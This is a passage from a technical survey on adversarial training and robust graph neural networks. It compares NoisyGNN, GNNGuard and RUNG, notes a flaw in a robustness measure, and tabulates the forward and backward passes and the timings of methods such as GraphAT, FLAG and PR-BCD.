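NoisyGNN halves the error on PubMed but makes little difference on Cora and Citeseer, and it does worse than the ordinary GCN on both heterophilous graphs. Random noise may match adversarial noise for clean accuracy, but these results don't support relying on random noise for defence.

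GNNGuard scored perfectly on Chameleon because it removed every edge in the graph, so no edge attack could affect it. This shows a weakness in the measure. The test counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it doesn't penalise the accuracy a model loses by ignoring edges. An adversarially trained GPRGNN that had stopped using neighbouring nodes would score equally well.

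### What a training step costs

Counting passes through the network gives a rough measure of computation that doesn't depend on hardware. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per weight update. GraphAT needs at least two of each. The first pair finds the perturbation, then a second forward pass evaluates it, and the final backward pass runs through both the clean and the perturbed copies of the network. Training against edge changes needs many more passes because it takes 20 attack steps per update. Xu and colleagues also train for longer, which brings their total to about 100 times that of ordinary training.

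A pass that needs a gradient for every possible edge takes much more computation than one that needs a gradient only for the features or weights. In Ngo and colleagues' timings on PubMed, the PGD search for one target node took 156 seconds, while PR-BCD took 3.3 seconds because it searches only a small block of possible edges at a time. On Cora, the two searches took about four seconds each. On ogbn-arxiv, PGD ran out of memory and PR-BCD took 13 seconds. These timings are for complete attacks rather than training steps, but they show why the block search matters for training on larger graphs.

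Robust architectures, an alternative to adversarial training, can be slow to train. RUNG, which cuts off very dissimilar neighbours, took 131 seconds to train on Cora and 4,265 seconds on PubMed, while NoisyGNN took 0.8 and 2.1 seconds.

The table lists the number of passes for each weight update. The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Measured time |
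|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | – |
| GraphAT | at least 2 | at least 2 | – |
| FLAG, three steps | 3 | 3 | 91 minutes with fewer epochs, against 88 for ordinary training; about three times as long with the usual number |
| Edge changes, Xu and colleagues | 21 | 21 | – |
| Edge changes, Gosch and colleagues | 21, or 42 with the attack on validation nodes | 21, or 41 with the attack on validation nodes | about 10 seconds per epoch on ogbn-arxiv with LR-BCD |
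| Injected nodes, Zheng and colleagues | 11 | 11 | – |
| WT-AWP | 2 | 2 | SAM, with the same number of passes, took 82.5 seconds against 41.0 for ordinary training |
| PerturbEmbedding, adversarial | slightly more than 1, plus the generator | slightly more than 1, plus the generator | faster than the other perturbations that Yang and colleagues timed on Cora |
| Random noise | 1 | 1 | – |
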